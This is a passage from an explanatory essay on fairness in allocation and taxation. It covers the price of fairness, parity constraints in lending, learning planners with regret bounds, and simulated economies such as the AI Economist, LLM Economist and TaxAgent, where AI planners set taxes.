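- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin

| People | Highest price, Nash welfare | Highest price, maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

A small computer network shows how the loss can get so large. Three links can each carry one unit of traffic. Three local users each need a different link, and six long-distance users each need all three. To maximize total traffic, the planner gives each local user a whole link, for a total of 3, and gives the long-distance users nothing. Under Nash welfare, each local user gets 1/3 and each long-distance user gets 1/9, for a total of 1⅔. That is 44% less, the largest possible loss for nine people. The loss is large because a long-distance user needs three times as much capacity as a local user for the same benefit.

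*Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) reports that researchers have confirmed the maximin limit for any number of people, and the Nash limit when that number is a perfect square, such as nine. Bertsimas and colleagues extended the analysis to other values of α in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012). With n people, the share of the maximum total that remains in the worst case is roughly proportional to n^(−α/(1+α)), so the possible loss grows with both α and n.

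In the machine-hours example, the prices were 33% and 50%, above the two-person limits of 9% and 11%. They can exceed these limits because the maximums are unequal, 30 units for A and 10 for B. If A made 100 units an hour, the price of maximin would be 98%.

Measuring each person's outcome as a percentage of their own maximum makes the maximums equal. Every division of the ten hours then has the same total, because one person's percentage rises by as much as the other's falls, so the price of fairness is zero. A price of fairness therefore means little without its unit. Output is the right unit if the planner can redistribute it later, but much less obviously right if the planner can't.

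Maximizing Nash welfare guarantees each of n people at least 1/n of their own maximum, even when those maximums differ, as long as the possible outcomes form a convex set. This is because no possible change from the Nash solution brings percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. If one person had less than 1/n of their maximum, raising them to that maximum would multiply their outcome by more than n, a gain of more than (n − 1) × 100%. The other n − 1 people can lose at most 100% each, so the gains would exceed the losses. With two people, maximizing Nash welfare therefore never gives up more than 50% of the largest possible total, however productive A becomes.

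### Parity constraints as hidden weights

Parity constraints turn into weights in the same way that floors do. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from a richer group and 100 from a poorer group. The expected profit per loan is spread evenly from −$40 to $60 in the richer group and from −$60 to $40 in the poorer one. If the lender maximizes profit, it approves 60 applicants from the richer group and 40 from the poorer one, and expects to earn $2,600.

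If the approval rates must be equal, the lender earns the most by approving 50 people in each group. It turns down richer applicants who would bring in less than $10 and accepts poorer applicants on whom it would lose up to $10. Its profit falls to $2,500. Without the equal-rate requirement, a lender would make the same decisions if it added $10 to the value of every loan to the poorer group and subtracted $10 from the value of every loan to the richer group.

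Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, prove that this works in general. A lender that maximizes profit while keeping the gap in approval rates below some limit acts as if it were balancing profit against a measure of welfare that counts approvals as good for the disadvantaged group and bad for the advantaged group. The smaller the permitted gap, the more weight the lender implicitly gives to this measure. If the lender in the example were allowed a gap of ten percentage points, the adjustment would be $5 instead of $10, and profit would fall by $25 instead of $100.

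No ordinary welfare function counts a loan to a richer person as a harm, but this penalty is unnecessary if the number of loans is fixed, because only the difference between the groups then matters. Adding $20 for the poorer group and subtracting nothing for the richer group would lead to the same decisions.

The hidden weights also fit only one set of applicants. If a recession cut the profit on every loan to the poorer group by $20, a lender that kept the $10 adjustments would approve 50 people in the richer group and only 30 in the poorer group. Under the parity constraint it would approve 40 in each, so the richer group would bear part of the loss. Rolf and colleagues' result is consistent with Liang and Lu's proof that parity and welfare can lead to different decisions, because although weights can match a parity constraint in any one population, the same weights may not match it in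 another.

### When stricter parity hurts every group

In the lending example, parity helps the poorer group because the lender can use a different cutoff for each group. A lender that must use one rule for everyone has fewer options. Suppose its most profitable rule approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and its next most profitable rule approves 35% and 30%. If the approval rates may not differ by more than ten percentage points, the lender switches to the second rule, and both groups and the lender are worse off.

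Hu and Chen show that real classifiers can behave like this. They study support vector machines, which separate approvals from rejections with a single straight boundary. The fairness constraint limits how strongly people's distance from the boundary can depend on their group. As the limit tightens, the boundary moves and the penalty for the classifier's errors grows. At first, nobody's decision changes, so the lender is worse off without any applicant benefiting. Then somebody's decision changes, but the method doesn't guarantee that it changes from rejection to approval.

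Hu and Chen measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who are approved. They prove that tightening the limit can make both groups and the lender worse off. They also trained classifiers on Adult, a standard dataset of American census records, and compared women with men. Neither group's welfare rose or fell steadily as the limit tightened, and some stricter settings were worse for both groups than looser ones.

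The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often. The constraint is a proxy for the gap in approval rates, so tightening it doesn't always narrow the gap. Welfare here means only the approval rate, so a loan that ends in eviction counts as a benefit. Regardless of these details, a designer who wants to help a disadvantaged group should check how many of its members would be approved under each setting, instead of assuming that the strictest setting is best for them.

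### Parity rules that a welfare planner would choose

Maximizing welfare sometimes satisfies a parity rule even when the rule isn't imposed as a constraint. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) examines when this happens under alpha-fairness. In its model, a planner can select only a fixed number of people, for example for loans or job interviews. Each person has a baseline, which is how well off they are if rejected, and a benefit from selection. The planner selects the people whose selection adds most to the objective.

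Suppose A has 20 and would gain 10, while B has 10 and would gain 6. A planner that maximizes the sum selects A, while one that maximizes Nash welfare selects B, because going from 10 to 16 is a larger percentage increase than going from 20 to 30. The choice switches from A to B when α rises above about 0.78.

Chen and colleagues apply this reasoning to two groups, where the disadvantaged group has a lower baseline, and compare three parity rules.

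| Parity rule | What must be equal across groups | When an alpha-fair planner satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of people selected | Usually at an α below 1, but sometimes at no α if selection harms some people |
| Equalized odds | Share of qualified people selected | If there are as many places as qualified people, only when it selects exactly the qualified people |
| Predictive rate parity | Share of selected people who are qualified | Almost automatically, if there are far fewer places than qualified people |

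In one scenario, disadvantaged people benefit somewhat less from selection than others do, and the planner selects 60% of the population. The planner selects both groups at the same rate when α is 0.833. A planner that maximizes Nash welfare (α = 1) would select a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of everyone else. Demographic parity therefore often helps disadvantaged people less than a widely used welfare function would.

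The opposite happens when selection can do harm. In another scenario, a third of the disadvantaged group would be worse off if selected, like people who take out a mortgage they can't repay and lose their home. If the planner has to select 80% of the population, no value of α leads to equal rates, because an alpha-fair planner selects everyone who would benefit before anyone who would be harmed.

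These results come from a simple model, which assumes that benefits are spread evenly within each group, that everyone in a group has the same baseline, and that the planner selects qualified people before unqualified people in the same group. Different assumptions would change the numbers, but the broader conclusion depends less on these assumptions. How much a parity rule helps people depends on how selection affects them, which the rule doesn't take into account.

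### Rights and bad data

A supporter of parity can reply that the rule is meant to protect people's right not to do worse because of their group, not to maximize welfare. The right holds, on this view, even when respecting it lowers the total. Hu and Chen accept that a sum of utilities leaves out some reasons to limit inequality. Chen and colleagues suggest that equalized odds may express equality of opportunity, and that demographic parity may reflect a wish to make up for past discrimination.

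This is a good answer to someone who complains that parity costs a lender money. It is much weaker when every group loses, because it is hard to see whose rights the rule then protects. Rights also usually belong to individuals, while a parity rule concerns group averages. In the lending example, the ten richer applicants whom the lender rejects because of the rule could say they are worse off because of their group.

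Another reply is that parity can protect people from bad data. Suppose the two groups of borrowers are equally profitable, but the lender's records understate the profit on every loan to the poorer group by $20. The table shows the lender's actual profit in this case and in the original case, where the records are right.

| | Records are right | Records understate the poorer group by $20 |
|---|---|---|
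| No constraint | $2,600 | $3,400 |
| Equal approval rates | $2,500 | $3,500 |

If the records are wrong, the parity constraint raises profit by $100, because it pushes the lender toward the decisions it would make with accurate records. If they are right, the constraint lowers profit by $100. The lender sees the same records in both cases, so it needs other evidence to tell whether they are right, such as a trial in which it approves some applicants at random and sees how many repay.

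Equalized odds doesn't offer this protection, because checking it requires the lender to know which applicants were qualified, including those it rejected. If its records are wrong about that, the lender can appear to satisfy the rule while treating one group worse. Checking demographic parity requires only a count of approvals in each group.

Weights based on estimated welfare are vulnerable to bad data too. Rolf and colleagues tested this with records of abalone, a kind of shellfish, where "welfare" meant leaving younger animals in the sea. Estimates from just 33 training examples allowed useful trade-offs between profit and welfare, but those from 16 were so poor that giving any weight to welfare reduced it.

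### Planners that learn while they allocate

Many planners start out knowing little about how much people benefit from their decisions, and have to learn from the results. While learning, they lose some welfare compared with the best fixed policy they could have chosen with full knowledge. Researchers call the total loss regret. If regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, the average loss per decision shrinks toward zero.

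In *Adaptive Maximization of Social Welfare* (2025), Cesa-Bianchi, Colomboni and Kasy explain why a planner shouldn't just maximize whatever it can observe. An algorithm that sets unemployment benefits could observe employment, but might maximize it by making unemployed people as miserable as possible. Welfare would be a better objective, but the algorithm can't observe it.

In the basic model, a planner sets a tax on one item. People arrive one at a time, and each buys if the item is worth at least the tax to them. The planner maximizes tax revenue plus λ times the buyers' surplus, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. It observes only whether each person buys. If the tax is 0.25, it can't distinguish a person who values the item at 0.30 from one who values it at 0.90, because both buy, although their surpluses are 0.05 and 0.65.

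To find out how large the surplus is, the planner has to charge higher taxes and see how many people still buy. Suppose the best tax is either 0.25 or 1. The planner may have to try taxes in between to find out which one is best, even if it already knows those taxes are worse than both.

Because of these extra experiments, regret over T people grows in proportion to T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve slower growth in general, and they give an algorithm that achieves this rate. A planner that maximizes only revenue and chooses from a fixed list of taxes can achieve T^(1/2), since it observes revenue directly. For a million people, leaving out constants, regret is 10,000 at the first rate and 1,000 at the second. Ignoring people's welfare therefore makes the learning problem easier, which gives designers a practical reason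 to ignore it.

The gap between the rates disappears in some cases. A welfare planner can also achieve T^(1/2) if everyone comes from the same unchanging population and expected welfare is a concave function of the tax, with no separate peaks. A revenue planner's rate worsens to T^(2/3) if it can set any tax instead of choosing from a list.

In the basic model, every buyer has the same weight, so inequality among buyers plays no role. The algorithm also extends to an income tax, where people with lower earning capacity can have higher weights. Regret is still a total over people, so the guarantee limits the overall welfare lost to experiments but not the share of that loss that falls on any one person.

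*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) includes inequality directly in the objective. In each round, a planner gives k identical resources, such as visits from a health worker, to k of n people. The planner doesn't know each person's average benefit. It chooses each person's chance of getting a resource and applies a social welfare function to everyone's expected benefit.

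Their algorithm first gives everyone a turn. It then estimates each person's average benefit as the highest value still plausible given the results so far, and sets each person's chance of a turn to maximize welfare under those estimates. The estimates are optimistic for people it knows little about, so it tends to try them more often. Over T rounds, regret is at most about n + √(nkT), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better in general. The guarantee holds for many welfare functions, from the plain sum to maximin.

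How much a planner has to learn depends on its welfare function. Suppose there is one resource to allocate per round, and A benefits three times as much from it as B. A planner that maximizes the sum gives it to A every time, and a maximin planner gives it to B three quarters of the time, so both need to know who benefits more. A planner that maximizes Nash welfare gives each of them an even chance, whatever their benefits, just as it gives A and B five machine-hours each. It therefore has almost nothing to learn in this setting, which keeps its regret close to zero.

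That advantage disappears when each option affects everyone at once, as the location of a clinic does. For such problems, the regret bound in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) grows roughly as T^((N−1)/N) for N people. That is T^(1/2) for two people but T^(9/10) for ten, which is barely slower than T.

Nash welfare, defined here as the geometric mean of everyone's outcomes, is very sensitive to small changes for people who get almost nothing. If nine people have 1 and the tenth has 0, Nash welfare is 0. Raising the tenth person's outcome to 0.001 raises Nash welfare to about 0.5, so a tiny error in estimating that person's benefit can change the result greatly. *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the best allocation in hindsight leaves everyone above a fixed minimum.

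Pardeshi and colleagues' planner equalizes people's chances rather than their results. They argue that, over many rounds, each person's average benefit will approach their expected benefit. That argument is reasonable for weekly visits, but not for a kidney transplant, where people who lose the lottery may not get another chance.

Their planner also counts only the benefit from the resource, and assigns zero to everyone who doesn't receive it. If a rich patient and a poor patient would benefit equally from a visit, it treats them the same, even under maximin. To favor the poor patient for being poor, the planner would need information on how well off each patient is without the visit, which the planner in Chen and colleagues' model has. Pardeshi and colleagues think their method could include this information.

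## Simulated economies in which an AI sets the taxes

Taxpayers in a working economy have more options than a buyer deciding whether to purchase a single taxed item. They can trade with one another, specialize, or earn more in one year and less in the next. Zheng and colleagues built the AI Economist, first presented in 2020 and published in final form in 2022, to train a tax planner that must handle such responses. Other researchers have since replaced its simulated workers with language models, added thousands of households and made governments compete. Most of the resulting planners favor some equality because of a formula or prompt that the researchers wrote.

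### Workers who gather, trade and build

The economy is a grid of 25 by 25 squares for four workers, or 40 by 40 for ten. Wood and stone appear on certain squares. Workers can move, collect these materials, sell them to each other for up to 10 coins apiece, or use one piece of each to build a house. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's fixed skill level. Workers gain utility from coins, each of which adds less than the one before, and lose utility from the effort that every action takes.

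The workers choose their own jobs through trial and error. Less skilled workers come to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled buy materials and build. Without taxes, the best builder works the most and still ends up with the highest utility. Zheng and colleagues adjusted the workers' skills and how much effort lowers their utility until incomes roughly matched the American distribution in 2018.

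Each run has 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of a year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0% to 100% in increments of five percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion different schedules. Everyone faces the same schedule. At the end of the year, the workers pay their taxes, and the revenue goes back to them in equal shares. The planner can see prices, what each worker owns and what each earned the year before. It can't see workers' skill, a limit that Mirrlees also assumed for the government in his theory of taxation.

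### Training the workers and the planner together

At each step, a worker's reward is the change in that worker's utility, and the planner's reward is the change in its objective. Training is hard because each side learns while the other is changing. An untrained worker spends effort on many actions that earn nothing. If high taxes then take most of its small earnings, it learns to stand still. Meanwhile, the planner is learning from workers who respond badly to every tax, so it misjudges the effects of them all.

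Zheng and colleagues therefore trained them in stages:

1. The workers practice for 50 million steps without taxes, while the cost of effort rises gradually.
2. Taxes begin, under a cap that also rises gradually. The planner has to choose mostly at random, so the workers meet many different schedules and learn how to respond to each.
3. The pressure to choose at random fades and the planner starts to optimize. Both sides keep learning, for up to a billion steps in total with taxes.

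The pressure comes from a bonus for unpredictable choices, called entropy regularization. When the researchers withdrew the bonus too quickly, the planner failed to improve. Even with all these measures, its score fell before it rose.

Repeated runs in the same setting ended with similar tax schedules, which suggests that the result isn't an accident of one run but doesn't prove that the planner found the best schedule. Rawat observes that for this and most similar methods, convergence means only that training stopped changing the policy, without any proof that it reached an equilibrium.

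### What the trained planner achieved

The researchers trained planners for two objectives. The first, which they call utilitarian, is a weighted average of the workers' utilities. The second is equality times productivity, where productivity is the total number of coins earned and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. They compared the results with an untaxed market, a simplified version of the American federal income tax, and a schedule calculated from Saez's formula. The trained planners did best on both objectives in all six versions of the economy, though in one version their lead over the American schedule on equality times productivity was not statistically significant. The table shows their gains over the Saez schedule in the main version.

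| Workers | Gain in weighted utility | Gain in equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

With four workers, the AI planner set its highest tax rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower rates just below and above that range. Income equality was at least 9% higher than under any alternative, and the best builder transferred 46% more to the others. The untaxed market always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality, so raising equality in this economy reduced output.

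Part of the planner's advantage comes from trade. Only the best of the four builders earns enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. When the rate in that bracket rises, that builder buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less, although the bracket never applies to them. Saez's formula leaves this loss out because it assumes that people respond to taxes independently. A planner that learns from experience can account for the loss without anyone describing it in advance.

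High earners also learned on their own to game the tax by bunching their income into some years and earning less in others. Suppose the rate is 60% on income between 39 and 160 coins and 20% on the rest. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays about 161 coins in tax. A worker who earns 320 coins in one year and nothing in the next pays about 112, because half of the income falls above the heavily taxed range. High earners didn't do this under the American schedule, where rates only rise with income and bunching would increase their tax. The trained planner's schedule lost revenue to gaming but still collected more than any other schedule.

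Workers in the simulation couldn't hide income from the planner, move abroad or vote it out. Rawat calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive," partly because it depends on the absence of such responses.

### Weights that favor low incomes

The AI Economist weights each worker's utility in inverse proportion to income, whereas a utilitarian planner usually counts everyone's utility equally. If four workers have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, the poorest gets 48% of the total weight and the others get 24%, 16% and 12%. The planner also favors the poor because an extra coin adds less utility for someone who has more.

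The effect of the weights is clearest in a simpler economy that Zheng and colleagues used to check their method. Its 100 workers don't trade and choose only how much to work, and the planner sets taxes once. The trained planner arrived at nearly the same tax schedule as Saez's formula, which is known to be right for such an economy. This is good evidence that the training works.

In this test, however, utility rises in a straight line with income. With equal weights, the best tax would be zero, for the same reason as in the earlier example with A and B. The whole tax is therefore due to the inverse-income weights. In the example, A always earns three times as much as B, so B's weight is three times A's, or 1.5 against 0.5 if the average is 1. Changing only the weights raises the best flat tax from zero to 20%, the tax that the planner with equal weights rejected.

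If the researchers had used equal weights, a successful planner would have learned to collect no tax, again matching the formula. The match shows that the planner can maximize the objective it is given, not that a worker with a quarter of the income should count four times as much.

The weights imply quite a strong aversion to inequality. The paper describes them in one place as the inverse of pretax income and in another as the inverse of the coins a worker holds. Under the second description, leaving effort aside, the planner's score in the simple economy equals the number of workers divided by the sum of 1/coins. This is the equal income in Atkinson's measure at an inequality aversion of 2. For workers with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, it is 19.2, so the planner would give up to 23% of all coins to make everyone equal. The numbers differ somewhat under the first description, but in the example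 with A and B the best tax is similar, at 20% with weights based on pretax income and about 22.5% with weights based on coins held.

### What equality times productivity implies

Multiplying equality by productivity looks like an even-handed compromise. It also amounts to a set of welfare weights, which one can work out from the definition. With N workers, Zheng and colleagues define equality as

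equality = 1 − Gini × N/(N − 1)

The Gini coefficient equals the sum of the gaps between all pairs of workers, divided by N times the total number of coins. When equality is multiplied by that total, the total cancels out of the second term:

equality × productivity = total coins − (sum of all gaps)/(N − 1)

Now rank the workers from the poorest, k = 1, to the richest, k = N, and give one more coin to worker k. The total rises by 1. The coin widens the gap with each of the k − 1 poorer workers and narrows the gap with each of the N − k richer ones, so the sum of gaps changes by (k − 1) − (N − k), or 2k − N − 1. As long as nobody's rank changes, the coin adds

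1 − (2k − N − 1)/(N − 1) = 2(N − k)/(N − 1)

| Workers | Weight of one more coin, from the poorest worker to the richest |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 0 |
| 4 | 2, 1.33, 0.67, 0 |
| 10 | 2, 1.78, 1.56, 1.33, 1.11, 0.89, 0.67, 0.44, 0.22, 0 |

With two workers, the objective is twice what the poorer one has, so the rule is maximin. With any number of workers, giving the richest a coin raises the objective only if it helps someone else, for example because the planner taxes it or because the richest worker spends it on a gatherer's wood. A coin of tax revenue adds 1 to the objective, since everyone shares it equally and the weights average 1. With four workers, taxing the top two therefore raises the objective and taxing the bottom two lowers it, if no one changes how much they work.

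The effect of a transfer on the score depends only on the two workers' ranks. Moving a coin from the richest of four workers to the second richest improves the score by 0.67, and so does moving one from the second poorest to the poorest, whether the two workers are one coin apart or a thousand. In Atkinson's measure, the weights depend instead on how much each person has.

Economists have long studied a similar rule, average income multiplied by 1 minus the ordinary Gini coefficient. *Evaluating the Impact of Regulatory Policies on Social Welfare in Difference-in-Difference Settings* (2023) cites work on it from 1978 and 1981. This rule omits the factor N/(N − 1), so the weights for four workers become 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25, and the richest worker still counts. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) notes that when every rank has a positive weight, the best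 allocation is always Pareto efficient. If the richest worker's weight is zero, the planner may be indifferent between two allocations even though the richest worker prefers one and the others have no preference.

The objective is less favorable to redistribution in another respect, because it counts coins but not effort. Without a tax, A has 30 coins and B has 10, so productivity is 40, equality is 0.5 and their product is 20. Under the 20% tax, A has 22.4 and B has 9.6. Equality rises to 0.6, but productivity falls to 32, so the product drops to 19.2. No flat tax gives a higher product than no tax in this example. The 20% tax makes B better off when effort is counted, but it leaves B with slightly fewer coins. Even though a planner with this objective gives the richer person's coins no weight, it rejects a tax that the "utilitarian" planner would choose.

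Something similar may have happened in the simulation. With ten workers, the planner set lower tax rates overall when it maximized equality times productivity than when it maximized weighted utility. Zheng and colleagues don't attribute the lower rates to effort, and they write that these economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the tax schedules.

### How strong a rival the Saez schedule was

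Zheng and colleagues used inverse incomes as the welfare weights in Saez's formula under both objectives. Their scores for equality times productivity therefore compare a planner trained for that objective with a formula set up for a different one, which would usually put the formula at a disadvantage. The gains on this measure, 12% and 8.6%, are also the larger ones in the table. A more closely matched comparison would have used a formula with rank-based weights that counts coins instead of utility.

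The ranking of the fixed tax schedules depends on the score used. The Saez schedule always beats the American one on weighted utility, but the American schedule often wins on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. Nobody designed the American schedule to maximize either score in this simulated economy.

The researchers also gave Saez's formula an advantage. An ordinary regression on the simulated incomes gives an elasticity of about 0.87, but they tried many values and used the one that scored best, about 3. They attribute the mismatch largely to trade between workers. Raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the formula's best top rate from 43% to 18%, with a at the American value of 1.5 and no weight on top earners. No government could choose an elasticity this way, because it would have to rerun its economy for each value. The gain in weighted utility, where the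 formula and the trained planner both favor low incomes, is thus the fairer test of what the training adds. With ten workers, that gain is 2%.

The Saez schedule in this economy is also regressive, meaning that rates fall as income rises. This is because the researchers capped workers' skills, which removes the very high incomes found in real countries. With those incomes included, the same formula would typically produce rising rates.

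The trained planner's tax schedule also depends on such details. In some versions of the economy, a barrier of water gives only some workers access to both materials. The planner maximizing equality times productivity taxes incomes from 204 to 510 coins less than incomes up to 84 if the two best builders are on the side with both materials, and more if they are on the other side. The 2020 version of the project reported a 16% gain over Saez on equality times productivity, and Zheng and colleagues emphasized at the time that the planner set a higher top tax rate than the alternatives. By 2022, the gain was 12% and the highest rates fell on the middle of the income distribution.

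Zheng and colleagues recommend neither course because they think real policymaking needs more realistic simulations. They also warn that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and hide the decision behind an AI system's results. They propose open code as a remedy, but this helps only if readers check the objective as carefully as the software.

### Taxpayers played by a language model

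In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used a large language model, a program trained to produce text, to play both the workers and the planner. Most of their experiments have 100 workers, with skills drawn from American census data. Each worker is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with a written character. Unlike simulated workers who learn by trial and error, these workers can start with opinions about taxes. One is an entrepreneur for whom "higher taxes feel like a punishment for success," and another is a teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. Workers choose how many hours to work, up to 100 a week.

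The planner changes the rates once every 128 steps, which gives the workers time to adjust, and can move each rate by up to 20 percentage points. The model stays the same during a run, but each new prompt lists the best schedules so far and their scores, and includes instructions to explore first and then settle on what worked. With both instructions, the planner reached 85% of the highest score, compared with 63% without the instruction to settle.

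In the main test, workers lose utility if they are dissatisfied with their taxes, and the language model decides whether each worker is satisfied. Compared with the American schedule, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% and a tuned Saez schedule raised it by 114%. According to the abstract, the planner improved on Saez, but the Saez schedule scored higher in both of the paper's tests of tax policy. This was almost guaranteed in the main test, because the researchers found the Saez schedule by varying the planner's schedule and keeping the best version. The AI Economist, by contrast, was compared with a formula built for a different objective.

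The size of these gains means little by itself, because utility has no natural zero. A rise from 10 to 19.3 is a gain of 93%, but if the scale had started 100 points lower, the same change would be a rise from 110 to 119.3, or about 8%. The tax schedules would still rank in the same order. The same caution applies to the AI Economist's gains in weighted utility, but not to its gains in equality times productivity, which is measured in coins.

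The concern for equality again comes from inverse-income weights. Karten and colleagues define welfare as the sum of each worker's utility divided by that worker's pretax income. Unlike the weights in the AI Economist, which always sum to 1, these grow when everyone becomes poorer. Suppose utility is the square root of income. If everyone's income falls to a quarter, before and after tax, each person's utility halves but each weight quadruples, so measured welfare doubles. A planner could therefore raise the score by discouraging work. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the spread of pretax incomes stayed about the same during training. But a better optimizer would be more likely to do this, and the researchers' comparison suggests that better models are better optimizers. Llama reached 90% of the highest score, while the larger GPT-4o reached 98%.

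The satisfaction penalty also makes the characters' political views part of the objective. Measured welfare falls if an entrepreneur resents a high tax, but not if a teacher approves of it. The planner in the main test set flatter rates in the lower brackets and cut the top rate by five points, which is not an obvious choice for weights that favor the poor. Rewriting the characters' views might change the result even if everyone's skill and income stayed the same.

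Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a run with three workers, two of them kept voting each other into office. Their utility stayed around 8,000, and the third worker's was about 25% lower. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every tax year, and welfare jumped when a good tax schedule won and drifted when a bad one did. A single run with three workers is weak evidence of how often majorities exploit minorities, but it illustrates that welfare weights protect people only while the planner maximizes weighted welfare. An elected planner needs votes, and two of the three workers can provide enough to win.

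### A planner asked what is best for society

A designer can also leave the objective out of the instructions. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 households over 120 months. A language model decides how much each household works and spends, and another copy of the model sets the taxes. The tax-setting copy's prompt lists everyone's income and wealth, past tax rates, and recent figures for productivity and equality, and includes the instruction to "build a society that you consider best for society."

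The researchers score the result on equality times productivity, which is a contentious calculation of welfare, although they say their approach avoids such calculations. They apply the score to wealth instead of income, and the formula in their appendix uses the ordinary Gini coefficient, so the richest of the 50 households has a weight of 0.02, compared with an average of 1. On that score, the language model did about as well as the American and Saez schedules for the first 40 months and better after that. Equality settled between 0.6 and 0.75 under the language model, compared with 0.6 to 0.65 under the American schedule.

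Why this planner gives weight to equality is unclear. The model may have learned to do so from its training text. It may also be responding to the prompt, which reports an equality score every month and notes that higher means more equal. A planner given only two figures may well try to raise both. Leaving the equality score out of the prompt would help to separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues got broadly similar results with other language models as the planner, but they used the same kind of prompt, so those results don't show which explanation is right.

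TaxAgent's results also differ from the AI Economist's on how equality affects output. The untaxed market is always the most productive in the AI Economist but the least productive in TaxAgent, where unemployment is above 10% without taxes and between 2% and 5% with them. If TaxAgent's result held in a real economy, a planner that maximized only output would also tax and redistribute, but it would treat equality only as a means to higher output. Wang and colleagues regard the finding as an advantage of their model over traditional ones. However, it depends on a language model's responses to prompts about a character's willingness to work, and nobody has shown that people would respond the same way. Because the two simulations give opposite results on whether taxes raise or lower output, they can't both be reliable guides to how redistribution would affect a country's output.

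### Larger economies and competing governments

Later simulations have many more households. Rawat describes TaxAI, a 2024 model based on American data in which up to 10,000 households work, save and face unpredictable incomes. A 2025 method tested in the same model raised output per person to four times its level under a Saez schedule and nineteen times its level under the American one. Gains this large from a change in tax rates seem implausible in a real country. The comparison also repeats the mismatch in the AI Economist, since Saez's formula doesn't maximize output. Moreover, output per person doesn't measure how the gains were distributed.

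Researchers have also extended what the planner can do. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a government in TaxAI learns to set a universal basic income as well as taxes. The planner's objective has changed less. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) trains a new kind of planner in the AI Economist's wood-and-stone economy and again measures overall social welfare as equality times productivity.

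*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most recent successor, models several governments, each with its own economy. Capital moves toward places that tax it less, so each government has to consider its rivals as well as its own households. With two governments, the new training method produced Gini coefficients of income and wealth about 5% lower, and output 4.1% higher, than another learning algorithm did. This is evidence about how to train such planners, but it doesn't show whether competition between governments is good or bad for equality.

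Each government in this model maximizes the product of two terms, the logarithm of output and 1 minus the Gini coefficient. Guo and colleagues say they use the logarithm to keep the numbers small, which makes training more stable. The logarithm also changes how much equality is worth. Suppose four people have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, and then only the richest person's coins double.

| Objective | Before | After |
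|---|---|---|
| Total coins | 100 | 140 |
| Total × (1 − Gini) | 75 | 85 |
| Equality × productivity, as in the AI Economist | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Logarithm of total × (1 − Gini) | 3.45 | 3.00 |

With the logarithm, the score falls when the richest person gains, even though nobody else loses, so a government trying to maximize the score would give up something to prevent that gain. The score falls because the logarithm makes a large rise in output count for less than the change in the Gini coefficient.

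How small it is depends on the unit used to count output. If the government counts in bags of 50 coins, the totals in the example are 2 and 2.8 instead of 100 and 140. The score then rises from 0.52 to 0.63, so the government favors a change it would oppose if it counted in coins.

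## Experiments in which an AI planner allocates to people

A planner that maximizes a plain total doesn't have this problem, because a change of unit multiplies every total by the same amount. Koster and colleagues trained such a planner without rewarding it for equality. It then allocated resources to people, whereas most of the tax planners above have been tested only on simulated workers. In the first experiment, players earned more in total under the planner than under any of the fixed rules, and their earnings were more equal than under the most productive fixed rule.

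### A pool that four people have to refill

Each game starts with a pool of 200 units. In every round, the planner divides the pool among four players, and each player decides how much to keep and how much to return. The returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which can hold at most 200 units. The units a player keeps are their surplus, which counts toward a cash bonus. The game ends after 40 rounds, a number the players don't know, or earlier if the pool runs out.

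If the planner hands out all 200 units and the players return five sevenths of them, or about 143 units, the pool grows back to 200. The players can therefore keep 57 units between them in every round. But each player gains by leaving the others to return units. If the planner always divides the pool equally, a player who returns one unit adds 1.4 units to the pool but gets only 0.35 units back in the next round.

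The researchers compared the trained planner with three fixed rules, all from one formula:

offer to a player = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × c/C

Here R is the size of the pool, c is what the player returned in the previous round, and C is the total that all four players returned in that round. Everyone gets the same share when w is 1 (equal allocation), and shares are proportional to what each player returned when w is 0 (proportional allocation). The mixed rule sets w at 0.5. All three rules make equal offers in the first round.

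Suppose four players get 50 units each in the first round and return 40, 30, 10 and 0. The 80 units they return grow to 112, which the rules divide as follows.

| Returned in round 1 | Equal | Mixed | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 42 | 56 |
| 30 | 28 | 35 | 42 |
| 10 | 28 | 21 | 14 |
| 0 | 28 | 14 | 0 |

Under the proportional rule, a single selfish round permanently excludes the last player, who gets nothing and so has nothing to return in any later round.

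### Training on imitations of people

Training a planner takes far more games than people could play, so the researchers first collected 537 games from human groups and trained neural networks to imitate the players. Each virtual player predicts how much a person would return, given the current offers, the pool and what has happened so far. The researchers then trained the planner on groups of four virtual players, rewarding it for the total that the players kept over 40 rounds.

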